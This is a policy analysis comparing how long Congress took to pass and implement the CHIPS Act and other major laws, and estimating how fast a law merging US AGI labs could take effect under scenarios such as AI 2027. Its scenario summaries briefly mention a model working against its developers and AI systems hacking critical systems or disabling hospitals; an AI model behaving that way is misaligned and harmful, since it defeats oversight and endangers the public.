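| House passes its version | February 4, 2022 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| Funding: CHIPS and Science Act signed | August 9, 2022 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
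| First call for applications | February 28, 2023 | 6.7 | 32.6 |
| First preliminary agreement | December 11, 2023 | 9.4 | 42.0 |
| Operation: first final award | September 24, 2024 | 9.5 | 51.5 |

The table lists no trigger because no single event prompted Congress to act. Officials had worried for years about relying on chip factories in East Asia, and the shortage that closed American car plants came after the bill was introduced. At the same pace, an AGI bill introduced on January 3, 2027, would be funded in March 2029 and lead to its first final award in April 2031.

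### Authorization without money

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the CHIPS for America Act on June 10, 2020. It would have given chipmakers a 40 percent tax credit, $10 billion to match state incentives and about $12 billion for research, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2020). The industry's trade association applauded the bill the same day. ProPublica's *S.3933* lists 11 cosponsors, five Democrats and six Republicans, but no major action after the day of introduction.

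The contents of Cornyn and Warner's bill moved quickly once the sponsors attached them to the annual defense bill. The Senate adopted Cornyn's amendment 96–4 on July 21, only 41 days after the two senators introduced their bill, according to BillSponsor's *Senate Amendment 2244 to Senate Amendment 2301*. The chip program became law less than seven months after the bill's introduction, when the Senate completed the override of Trump's veto 81–13 on New Year's Day, according to the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021).

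But the Commerce Department had no money to use its new power to subsidize chip factories. Thomas (2022) points out in *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama* that the final text did not even set funding targets. It also dropped the tax credit. Sponsors of an AGI project might mistake a similar result for a victory, even though it would leave the project without money.

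### Why the money took another 19 months

By early 2021 the case for the money was easy to see. Carmakers had cut their chip orders at the start of the pandemic, and electronics companies had taken over that factory capacity. When carmakers wanted chips again, there weren't enough. Senator Dick Durbin told the Senate that a Jeep plant in Belvidere, Illinois, had shut down in March and might lay off as many as 1,640 people. Ford's Chicago plant, which supported 5,800 jobs, was idle through April.

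Thomas thinks Congress always seemed likely to approve the money. He blames the slow progress largely on Schumer, who decided early in 2021 to put the chip money into a much larger bill on science and competition with China. Schumer hoped the popular chip money would help the rest of the bill pass.

The plan worked at first. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the larger bill on May 12, and the full Senate passed it on June 8 by 68–32, with $52 billion for chips. But senators were already trying to add their own priorities to the bill, and they filed hundreds of amendments. Cantwell asked for unanimous consent to add 42 of them at once, and Rand Paul objected, complaining that the bill added more than $250 billion to the debt. Marco Rubio, who had helped introduce the original chip bill, voted against the larger one.

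The House wanted a different bill, with more protection for basic science and less emphasis on China. A year after Congress authorized the chip program, the Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that no House bill funded it. In November 2021, congressional leaders tried to attach the Senate's package to the next defense bill, but Senate Republicans said they would block it. In the *Pelosi, Schumer Joint Statement on Bicameral Agreement* (2021), the two leaders promised that the chambers would "immediately begin" working out a compromise.

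The House first had to pass a bill, which it did on February 4, 2022, by 222–210, with one Republican in favor. The bill ran to nearly 3,000 pages, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 2022). The two chambers did not finish appointing negotiators until May 4, and some members gave their opening remarks on May 12, almost six months after the leaders' promise. The Senate alone sent 26 negotiators, more than a quarter of its members, according to the U.S. Senate's *Bills in Conference* (2022).

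They also had to settle many issues unrelated to chip factories. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trade Policy Side-by-Side* (2022) described the divide over trade as among the widest between the two bills. The House, for example, wanted to greatly expand Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Many of the disputes over research did not follow party lines and were easier to compromise on.

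An AGI bill would have the same problem if it included money that both parties wanted. Members would try to add export controls, limits on state AI laws, help for displaced workers and other measures they had failed to pass separately. More popular funding would let the bill include more of these measures, which might delay its passage.

### The threat that stopped the bill, and what revived it

On June 30, 2022, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to end the talks. He had voted for the Senate bill a year earlier, but he objected that Democrats were negotiating a climate, energy and tax bill that they planned to pass by simple majority through reconciliation. McConnell wrote that there would be "no bipartisan USICA" (the Senate's competition bill) while they did so, in a tweet quoted in Axios' *McConnell threatens to kill China competition bill* (2022). Republicans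 left the negotiations within days.

The companies badly wanted the money but could not prevent this. Two weeks earlier, dozens of chief executives, including those of Microsoft, Alphabet and Lockheed Martin, had urged Congress to act, according to Roll Call's *McConnell threatens support for China bill, citing budget talks* (2022). Cornyn blamed Schumer for the breakdown, complaining on July 11 that Schumer had thrown a grenade into the end zone when the chip money was "on the five-yard line" (Office of Sen. John Cornyn, 2022).

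Senator Joe Manchin, the Democrat whose vote the other bill depended on, broke the deadlock, whether or not he meant to. In mid-July he said he would support only a narrow health care bill, which left Republicans little reason to keep blocking the chip money over the other bill. Lawmakers dropped the disputed trade and foreign policy provisions and kept the chip money, a 25 percent tax credit and most of the science provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Takes Decisive Action to Advance United States Leadership in Tech Innovation* said this text largely followed agreements negotiators had reached before the talks stopped.

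Schumer put it into H.R. 4346, an unrelated bill to fund Congress's own operations that had already passed both chambers in different forms. The action log in BillSponsor's *House Bill 4346* shows how fast the rest went:

- **July 19:** the Senate voted 64–34 to take up the bill.
- **July 26:** it voted 64–32 to end debate.
- **July 27:** it passed the bill 64–33.
- **July 28:** the House agreed, 243–187.
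- **August 9:** President Biden signed it.

A few hours after the Senate vote, Schumer and Manchin announced that they had agreed on a reconciliation bill after all, with $369 billion in climate-related spending. Cornyn called it a betrayal and "an absolute declaration of political warfare". House Republican leaders told their members to vote against the chip bill, but 24 voted for it anyway. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, supported its contents but voted no in protest. If Schumer and Manchin had announced their deal a day earlier, the Senate might well have stopped the chip bill again, since the bill had only four more votes than it needed to end debate.

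The House voted only 28 days after McConnell's threat, but Congress had already been working on the bill for two years.

### From the money to the first award

The Commerce Department set up a CHIPS Program Office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress had let the department spend up to 2 percent of the main fund on staff, administration and oversight, so the office could hire people without waiting for another appropriation. The department aimed to invite applications within six months of the signing. It did so on February 28, 2023, 19 days late (calculated from dates in Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

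Choosing the winners took far longer. The first preliminary agreement, with the defense contractor BAE Systems, came in December 2023. The first final award, of up to $123 million, went to Polar Semiconductor in September 2024, more than 25 months after Biden signed the law. The much larger awards to TSMC and Intel followed in November. The first large payments came at the end of the year, when TSMC received $1.5 billion and Intel $1.1 billion.

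According to the list of awards in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the department announced 18 of its 19 final awards between November 15, 2024, and January 17, 2025, after Trump had won the election and before he took office. Many of the companies had been negotiating since the spring or summer, so some of those awards were probably due anyway. Still, officials seem to have been able to finish much faster when they had a deadline.

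Part of the delay came from checking that companies could build what they promised, and some came from conditions that served other goals. Companies that wanted more than $150 million had to plan for their workers' child care and agree to share unexpectedly high returns with the government. For an award above $3 billion, the president had to certify to Congress that it was necessary. These conditions may be worthwhile, but each gave the government and the companies more to negotiate.

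Companies also changed their plans while they waited. GlobalFoundries reportedly put off plans to build a New York factory until the law passed, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its subsidy as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. But a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill. A merger bill would give AI labs similar notice. They might speed up a training run to finish it before the merger, or stop building data centers they expected to lose.

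The program was not secure even after the awards. In March 2025 Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the act, and his administration set out to renegotiate the deals, including Intel's, which became a government stake in the company. As of June 2026, 12 companies with preliminary agreements had no final award on public record. The department pays companies as they reach project milestones, the last of which it expects in 2033.

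### What happened to the science money

The act appropriated money for chips but only authorized spending for most of the research programs, as the White House's *Bills Signed* (2022) shows. The authorized sums were larger than the chip money. Over five years, they included $81 billion for the National Science Foundation and $67 billion for the Energy Department, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that opposed the law.

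Congress provided far less than that. For 2024 the act authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress appropriated $9.1 billion, less than it had provided the year before. For 2025 the authorized amount rose to $16.7 billion and the appropriation did not change. Over the first three years the foundation received about $28 billion of the $44 billion authorized, or 63 percent. One reason for the shortfall was a 2023 agreement on the federal debt limit, which capped annual spending less than a year after Congress had authorized the expansion.

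So the same law, with the same supporters, provided money for the chip program but left the science program dependent on annual appropriations. An AGI project that got only an authorization might be well known from the start but have too little money to combine anything.

### Whether a merger law would be slower or faster

CHIPS was in most respects easier to pass than a law merging the AGI labs would be. It offered companies money, and no company had to take it. A merger law would have to force at least one lab to join, and Microsoft and Alphabet, which lobbied for CHIPS, would probably oppose it. Factories could also go to many states, and some Republicans who normally dislike subsidies supported CHIPS partly because they expected investment in places like Texas and Ohio. A merged AGI lab would have less to offer most members of Congress, apart from data centers that many of their voters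 may not want.

The votes would also be harder to get. Sanders opposed the chip money each time the Senate voted on it because he saw it as a gift to profitable corporations. His final budget objection failed 64–33, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2022). He would probably also oppose a merger law that paid the labs' owners generously.

An AGI law might pass faster than CHIPS did, because CHIPS was never really an emergency. The shortage was painful, but new chip factories usually take two to four years to build. Durbin said the bill would address "our immediate market needs", but no subsidized factory could have opened in time to restart the Jeep plant that summer. Members could therefore hold up the money over a trade dispute without making the shortage much worse. If an AI system had just disabled hospitals, or a rival was about to overtake the American labs, delay would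 do obvious harm, and leaders would have a reason to keep the bill short.

The 19-month wait for money came mostly from decisions leaders could have made differently, such as tying the chip money to a larger package. Once they had a narrow bill and 60 votes, they needed three weeks from the first Senate vote to the president's signature. Congress could perhaps pass an emergency AGI law about as fast if someone had already written it and the leaders of both parties agreed. But nobody has written one, whereas the chip bill's sponsors in July 2022 had a program that was already law, a price both chambers had accepted, and text from months of negotiation.

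An emergency would do less to speed up the work after enactment. If the law named the labs, officials could skip the competition for awards, which took almost 19 months from the first call for applications to the first final award. But they would have to value the companies, get security clearances for the staff and defend the takeover in court, and some of the companies would not want an agreement. The Commerce Department had willing applicants and $39 billion for factory subsidies, and still took more than two years to sign its first final contract.

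## How fast Congress has passed other large laws

Congress has sometimes moved much faster than it did on the CHIPS Act. It created NASA within ten months of the first Soviet satellite launch, and it approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. The table lists the dates for nine laws that created institutions, spent large sums or forced changes on companies.

| Law | Trigger | Introduction | Enactment | Funding | Operation | Days from introduction to enactment |
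|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Aeronautics and Space Act (created NASA) | Oct. 4, 1957 (Sputnik) | Apr. 14, 1958 | July 29, 1958 | Aug. 27, 1958 | Oct. 1, 1958 | 106 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act (federal airport screening) | Sept. 11, 2001 (attacks) | Sept. 21, 2001 | Nov. 19, 2001 | Dec. 18, 2001 | Feb. 17, 2002 | 59 |
| Homeland Security Act (merged 22 agencies) | Sept. 11, 2001 (attacks) | June 24, 2002 | Nov. 25, 2002 | Mar. 1, 2003 | Mar. 1, 2003 | 154 |
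| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (bank rescue) | Sept. 15, 2008 (Lehman) | Sept. 29, 2008 | Oct. 3, 2008 | Oct. 3, 2008 | Oct. 28, 2008 | 4 |
| CARES Act (pandemic aid) | Mar. 13, 2020 (national emergency) | Mar. 19, 2020 | Mar. 27, 2020 | Mar. 27, 2020 | Apr. 3, 2020 | 8 |
| National AI Initiative Act (coordinates federal AI research) | None clear | Mar. 12, 2020 | Jan. 1, 2021 | None of its own | Jan. 12, 2021 | 295 |
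| Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (roads, bridges, broadband) | None clear | June 4, 2021 | Nov. 15, 2021 | Nov. 15, 2021 | Jan. 14, 2022 | 164 |
| TikTok divestiture law | None clear | Mar. 5, 2024 | Apr. 24, 2024 | Not needed | Jan. 22, 2026 | 50 |
| GENIUS Act (rules for dollar-backed digital tokens) | None clear | Feb. 4, 2025 | July 18, 2025 | Not needed | By Jan. 18, 2027 | 164 |

Leaders in a hurry often insert new text into an unrelated bill that has already advanced. In those cases, the introduction date is the day a member first formally offered the text. The start of operation is the first purchase of bank shares for the 2008 rescue, the first small-business loans for the CARES Act, the first money from a new bridge program for the infrastructure law, and the completed sale for the TikTok law. The Department of Homeland Security started with the budgets of the agencies it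 absorbed.

### How Congress created NASA in less than a year

On the night the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader of the Senate, contacted Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee. By Monday they had given the inquiry to a subcommittee that Johnson chaired. This kept it away from Senator Stuart Symington, whom they thought too partisan to lead it. This account comes from NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), which records the memories of seven participants.

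The White House played down Sputnik at first. President Eisenhower said it did not bother him "one iota", and his chief aide dismissed the idea of playing "outer space basketball" with the Russians. Playing it down became harder on November 3, when the Soviets launched a second satellite six times as heavy as the first. Johnson's subcommittee began hearings on November 25 and heard 73 witnesses. On December 6, during the hearings, an American satellite launch failed on television.

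By January 1958 senators had introduced rival bills that would have given jurisdiction over space to different committees. Johnson proposed a special committee on February 5, and the Senate created it the next day without dissent and sent it all the space bills. The House set up its own committee a month later, under Majority Leader John McCormack. In between, Congress used a military construction law to let the Pentagon run any space projects the president chose for one year, so work could continue while Congress decided who should be in charge. Congress could pass a similar stopgap before an AGI law, though the Pentagon already had rockets to work on in 1958 and has no frontier lab today.

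On March 5, Eisenhower ordered the Budget Bureau to write an administration bill, and NASA reports that the draft was ready in three weeks. He sent it to Congress on April 2. The House committee heard 48 witnesses in 17 days, and the Senate committee heard 20 in six days. The House passed its bill on June 2 and the Senate passed its own on June 16, according to a short history by NASA.

The last serious dispute was over a policy board in the Senate version, which Eisenhower thought would take over his authority. On July 7 Johnson suggested that Eisenhower chair the board. He agreed, and both chambers passed the final text nine days later.

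NASA opened 362 days after Sputnik's launch, on October 1, 1958. It could start so soon because most of it already existed. It absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research agency, which brought more than 8,000 employees and over $100 million, according to *Birth of NASA*. The government did not have to take over a company or persuade its engineers to stay.

Congress kept control of the money rather than give it up to save time. On August 20 the Senate voted 86–0 to insist on barring funds for NASA that Congress had not authorized, according to Voteview's *85th Congress > Senate > Vote 292*. The spending bill, U.S. Congress' *Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1959* (1958), became law a week later.

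Gerald Siegel, one of Johnson's aides, maintained that Congress would not have passed a Space Act in 1958 without Johnson, though it might have done so in 1959 or 1960. Several participants in the event had worked for Johnson, and his presidential library helped organize it, so they may have given him too much credit. The scientist Guyford Stever agreed that Johnson had sped things up but thought a space program was inevitable. If Siegel was even roughly right, the same shock could have produced the same agency one or two years later. George Reedy, another aide, wondered whether "maybe we went too fast".

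### The 2008 bank rescue

Five days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a draft bill about three pages long. It would have given him $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets and barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Congressional leaders negotiated a longer version in a little over a week. On September 29 Representative Barney Frank offered it to the House as an amendment to a tax bill for military families and volunteers, according to the Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008).

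The House rejected the rescue bill, 228–205. President Bush, both parties' leaders and both presidential candidates supported it, but many members faced angry voters in an election five weeks away. The Dow Jones index fell by about 7 percent that day.

Four days of heavy lobbying followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession*. Senate leaders added tax breaks and disaster relief for the Midwest, and the Senate passed the new version 74–25 on October 1. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* compares the two versions. House Republican leader John Boehner pointed to other changes his members had won, including a higher limit on deposit insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2008). On October 3 the House passed the bill 263–171, with 58 more votes in favor than on Monday.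 The bill had grown from Paulson's three pages to 451. Bush signed it quickly, according to JURIST's *$700 billion US financial rescue bill becomes law* (2008).

In 2008, stocks fell sharply within hours of the House's first vote, which rejected the bank bailout. Members who voted down a merger of the AI labs would probably not see such a clear signal. The danger would be just as hard to measure the next morning, unless an AI system was causing visible damage at the time.

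The law's broad wording mattered as much as how fast it passed. Its definition of "troubled assets" let the secretary buy almost any financial instrument if he judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. Paulson soon decided to buy shares in banks instead of their mortgage assets. On October 13 he called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed them all to accept the investment, including those that said they did not need the money. On October 28 the Treasury bought $115 billion of shares in eight of them.

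So a law that most people understood as a plan to buy bad mortgages made the government a large shareholder in America's biggest banks within a month. Officials could use a similarly vague AGI law to take stakes in labs that Congress thought it was only funding. As a check in 2008, Congress released half the money at first and gave itself 15 days to object before the Treasury could use the rest, but the president could have vetoed a resolution to block it.

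### The TikTok law and its deadline

The TikTok law is the only one of the nine written to change a single company's owner. It required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. Representatives Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced it on March 5, 2024, and a House committee approved it 50–0 two days later. The bill stalled in the Senate, but Congress then moved it into the foreign aid package, and it became law 50 days after it was introduced.

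Those seven weeks came after almost four years of failed attempts. Trump tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020, and judges blocked him. In 2023 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the RESTRICT Act, which would have let the Commerce Department restrict technology from several hostile countries. The Biden White House supported it, but critics in both parties thought its powers were far too broad, and it never got a vote. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi's bill was easier to defend because it named its main target.

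The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law two days before the law's deadline of January 19, 2025 (Prakash, *Ticking Clock for TikTok*). Trump took office the day after the deadline and suspended enforcement for 75 days (White House, *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*). The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well under way. Trump did not certify this. A House Republican Policy Committee memo lists three more delays that year, on April 4, June 19 and September 16.

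The April order, the White House's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025), directed the Justice Department not to penalize anyone for breaking the law during the delay. A later order also said that states and private parties could not enforce the law, according to Digital Policy Alert. In late September, Trump approved a plan for the sale and suspended enforcement for another 120 days. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay Policy Update* (2025) reported that Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX would control about 45 percent of the American business. The sale closed on January 22, 2026, which was 638 days after the law was enacted and a year after its deadline.

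The president could still delay the law even though Congress had passed it by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously. A president who favored one lab could likewise delay that lab's obligations under a merger law. Congress could reduce that risk by letting rival companies or state attorneys general sue to enforce deadlines, but this would also give opponents of the project more chances to delay it in court.

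### What the fast laws had in common

The fastest laws followed a visible shock. Congress passed the CARES Act two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency, and the aviation security law 69 days after September 11. But the Homeland Security Act, also a response to the attacks, took 440 days. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a new department in October 2001, and the White House opposed the idea until the following June. The TikTok law shows that Congress can also move quickly without a shock, at least when the text is short and the subject familiar.

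Congress can pass a law faster when the executive branch writes the first draft, as it did for the Space Act and the bank rescue, because members start from a complete text and know what the president will sign. A draft doesn't guarantee passage, though. Congress eventually rejected the one the War Department had ready in 1945. President Clinton's 1993 health care plan ran to 1,342 pages, and his staff had written most of it without the members who would have to pass it. It died the next year without a floor vote in either chamber.

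Party leaders can save months by bypassing the usual committees, as they did with the CARES Act and the bank rescue. Johnson got a similar result by creating a new committee and running it himself. Leaders can also use the same control to delay a bill. The Senate passed the infrastructure bill 69–30 on August 10, 2021, but the House did not pass it until November 5. House Democrats spent most of that time trying to tie it to a larger social spending bill, much as Schumer tied the CHIPS money to other priorities.

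Congress can postpone decisions it has no time to make by giving officials broad discretion. Paulson could choose what to buy, and the CARES Act set aside $454 billion to support lending through the Federal Reserve but left many of the details to officials. But a request for discretion delayed the Homeland Security Act. Senate Democrats blocked the bill for weeks because President Bush wanted the power to set aside union and civil service rules in the new department, and they gave way only after losing seats in the November 2002 elections. Democrats in 2027 would have at least as much reason to refuse Trump broad powers over AI.

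The last advantage is that few organized groups stood to lose. The CARES Act sent money to households, businesses, hospitals and states, and the Senate passed it 96–0. The aviation law took business away from private screening companies, which makes it the closest of the nine to a takeover. The government replaced their staff with more than 40,000 federal screeners within a year. But those companies were small and unpopular after the attacks, and the government could train new screeners in weeks, whereas it could not replace the research staff of OpenAI or Anthropic that way.

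Even a bill with hardly any opponents can be slow. The National AI Initiative Act threatened no industry and still took 295 days, because nothing bad would happen if Congress waited. It became law as part of the annual defense bill. A wealthy industry supported the GENIUS Act, but an early attempt to open debate in the Senate failed, partly because Democrats objected to the Trump family's digital currency business.

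A severe AI emergency could be the shock that prompts a merger bill, and it could lead the White House to draft the bill and congressional leaders to focus on it. The bill would almost certainly still face organized opposition from those who stood to lose, since it would give the government control of some of the richest companies in the country. None of the nine laws had to overcome opponents that strong.

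### How few bills become law

A table of enacted laws makes Congress look faster than it is because it leaves out bills that failed. The RESTRICT Act and Clinton's health plan are missing, for example, even though both had a president's support. The bank rescue would be missing too if it had not gained 58 votes in the House between its defeat on September 29 and its passage on October 3.

In the 2021–22 Congress, 362 of the 15,234 bills and joint resolutions introduced became public laws. That is 2.4 percent, calculated from figures in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024), compared with 4.9 percent in the Congress that created NASA. The average public law has since grown from under 3 pages to 24, because Congress passes fewer laws and puts more into each one.

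The current Congress had passed 121 laws by mid-October, the second fewest at that point in four decades, according to DeSilver's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026). From January through August 2026, members introduced 5,260 bills and joint resolutions, and 34 public laws were enacted, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Many of this year's laws are a page or two long and deal with matters such as tick research or the boundary of a park. Two spending laws make up two-thirds of the pages enacted from January to early November, based on page counts in the National Archives' *Public Laws*.

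A Congress enacts many of its laws near the end of its term. The 118th Congress had enacted only 106 laws by mid-October of its second year but finished with 274, the last law number listed in the National Archives' *118th Congress*. The current Congress had enacted 155 by December 3, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026). The latest of these, an affordability and jobs law, was a House bill whose text the Senate replaced with its own. The president signed it two weeks after the Senate passed it.

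The 2.4 percent figure is too low for a bill that the president and congressional leaders want. Members introduce many bills to make a point, and they often file the same text in both chambers, so at least one copy must fail. The figure also misses bills that pass inside larger ones. GovTrack.us' *Congress’s productive 2025 (And don’t let anyone tell you otherwise)* found that 196 bills became law in 2025 when those are included, compared with 61 by the usual count. If an AGI project passed, it would very likely be as part of a larger bill. But for a bill without strong backing, like most AI bills of 2026, a few percent is a reasonable starting estimate.

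### Why the median is not a forecast

The nine laws took a median of 106 days from introduction to enactment. This doesn't show that Congress needs only about three and a half months to pass a large law, or that an AGI project introduced in January could be law by spring.

The median depends heavily on which laws are in the table. Adding two more, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and CHIPS (measured to the passage of the law that funded it), raises it to 154 days. Adding failed bills would change it far more. If the table included ten comparable failures alongside the nine successes, more than half of the bills would never have become law, so there would be no median time to passage.

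How long a law took also depends on when you start counting. The bank rescue took four days from when its text was formally offered, 13 days from Paulson's draft and 18 from Lehman's bankruptcy. The TikTok law took 50 days from introduction but almost four years from Trump's first attempt at a ban. Nobody has yet drafted a merger bill, so it would have to go through those earlier stages as well.

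The time from enactment to operation varies even more, from a week for the first CARES Act loans to 21 months for the TikTok sale. The quick starts were mostly programs that handed out money or took over existing public agencies. The TikTok law, which required an unwilling owner to sell a valuable business, took the longest of the eight laws known to be in operation, even though it involved only one sale.

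## Whether a law could arrive within the time the scenarios allow

ByteDance took 21 months to complete the sale that the TikTok law required. In one well-known takeoff scenario, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains) arrives less than half that time after the White House's first serious alarm. Other scenarios leave about three years. Whether Congress could act in time depends partly on how fast it moves and partly on when someone tells it there is an emergency.

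### What the government does in the scenarios

The modern idea of a merged national project owes a lot to *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected officials in Washington to become frightened around the end of 2026, perhaps after a model hacked critical systems or Chinese spies were found in the labs. He expected a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

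Aschenbrenner describes no bill, and calls the details "a story for another day". He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), possibly through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government that works like a defense contract. He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He also wants Congress involved as a check on the project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

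Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better so far than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he checked were on track by May 21, 2026. By then, the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the president had not used the Defense Production Act for a project. Dubach calls his verdict on the political forecasts provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

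Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, go month by month. Their story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is a few months ahead of its American rivals:

- **February 2027:** OpenBrain shows officials a model that is almost as good as the best human hackers. The president receives a memo with options up to full nationalization and decides to wait. China then steals the model.
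- **March:** OpenBrain's AI surpasses its best programmers.
- **August:** AI surpasses the best human AI researchers. The White House draws up a plan to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.
- **October:** A whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest model may be working against its developers. Congress issues subpoenas.
- **December:** If the race continues, OpenBrain has superintelligence.

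In *AI 2027*, Congress has passed no law by October. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts are "too slow, too divided" or too deferential to the president, and also out of the loop. The fifty government officials who know what the February model can do all work for the executive branch. When the White House wants more control in October, it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create a joint oversight committee.

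The closest thing to a merger comes in an alternative ending in which the United States slows down. According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The act probably doesn't authorize this, since it no longer lets the president requisition property. He would need a new law to force the sale, unless the companies chose not to sue.

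The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates back. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did nothing to delay it. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he still thought superintelligence was probably only a few years away.

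*AI 2040* proposes an alternative to a national project that would keep the labs separate. Scott Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training their own models, in data centers that American and Chinese inspectors could monitor. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so even this plan would face a delay that Congress could not eliminate by passing a law.

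None of these scenarios explains how one lab would absorb another. Barnett and Scher, who based their national project scenario on stories by Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, list this as an open research question.

### When the clock starts

The table shows how many months each scenario leaves before superintelligence, counting from different events. Aschenbrenner gives pairs of years, such as "27/28", which the table counts as the start of the second year.

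| Starting point | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| The White House takes the danger seriously | 36 | 10 |
| AI automates much of programming | 24 | 9 |
| AI takes over AI research | 12 | 4 |
| Congress learns how serious it is | 36 | 2 |
| Superintelligence exists | 0 | 0 |

The gap is widest in the row for Congress. Aschenbrenner imagines the Pentagon and Congress receiving worried briefings at about the same time. In *AI 2027*, members of Congress learn the truth from a newspaper eight months after the president's advisers do. Requiring labs or officials to report dangerous capabilities to congressional leaders could therefore save more time than any change to Senate procedure.

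Kokotajlo and colleagues think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, Congress would have 10 months instead of two, and the White House would have 50 instead of 10. At the fast end, the White House would have only two months, and no law could plausibly pass in time to matter.

### A worked estimate

The next table illustrates, but does not forecast, how many months a merger law and project might take. Each duration comes from a law or case that historians and officials have timed, except the one for temporary leaders in the fast case, which is an assumption.

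| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 (Space Act) | 3 (War Department's atomic bill) | 9 (Homeland Security Act) |
| Passage | 2 (aviation security law) | 5 (Homeland Security Act) | 7 (first CHIPS law) |
| Funding after passage | 0 (bank rescue) | 1 (NASA) | 19 (CHIPS) |
| Appointing leaders | 0 (temporary officials) | 5 (Atomic Energy Commission takes over) | 8 (its confirmation hearings end) |
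| Court challenges | 2 (steel seizure) | 9 (TikTok law) | 9 (TikTok law) |
| Merging operations | 3 (government takes over airport screening) | 12 (it replaces the screeners) | 26 (CHIPS, from money to first final award) |
| **Law signed** | **3** | **8** | **16** |
| **Merged project works** | **6** | **25** | **61** |

The totals are shorter than the sums of the steps because some steps can overlap. Once the president signs the law, Congress can fund the project, the Senate can consider nominees to lead it, and the courts can hear challenges at the same time. The middle case assumes that the merger waits for permanent leaders but that judges let work continue during the lawsuits. In the slow case, everything waits for money, and by the time it arrives the leaders are in place and the lawsuits are over. If each step waited for the one before it, the totals would be 8, 35 and 78 months.

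In the fast case, both the law and the project arrive within 12 months. In the middle case, the law arrives within 12 months but the project takes 25, one month past the 24-month mark. The inputs are too rough for that one-month difference to mean much. If a court froze the work until the Supreme Court ruled, the middle-case total would rise to 29 months. In the slow case, the law is signed within 24 months but is not funded until month 35.

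The fast column combines the fastest times from several different laws, none of which was that fast at every step. If each of the six steps had an even chance of going this quickly, and the chances were independent, all six would do so only once in 64 tries. The true odds are probably better, because the same emergency would speed up every step. However, every column assumes that the bill passes.

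A merged project that took 25 months to get working would fit easily within Aschenbrenner's three years, but it would be ready 15 months after *AI 2027* ends. The AI Futures Project's newer estimate has superintelligence arriving at the start of 2030 at the earliest. To be working by then, the project would need a trigger by about December 2027.

Waiting until after the 2028 presidential election would probably be too late. In *AI 2040*, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 campaign, according to SmarterX, a company that covers AI for businesses. If the Congress elected that year started drafting in January 2029 and moved at the middle pace, the president would sign the law that September and the project would start working in February 2031. The government would have legal authority over the labs before superintelligence arrived, but it wouldn't have a functioning lab until afterward.

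### Why merging could take longer than legislating

Most of the time in the middle estimate comes after the law is signed. Even if Congress passed the law on the day of the trigger, the merged project would still need 17 months.

Aschenbrenner wants a couple of years' warning so that officials can learn the subject, secure the labs and "build a functioning merged lab". In *AI 2027*, China begins to combine its AI companies in mid-2026, and its best researchers take about a year to come together. The Chinese government does not have to wait for a legislature or an appeals court, so for the United States a year seems more like a minimum than an average.

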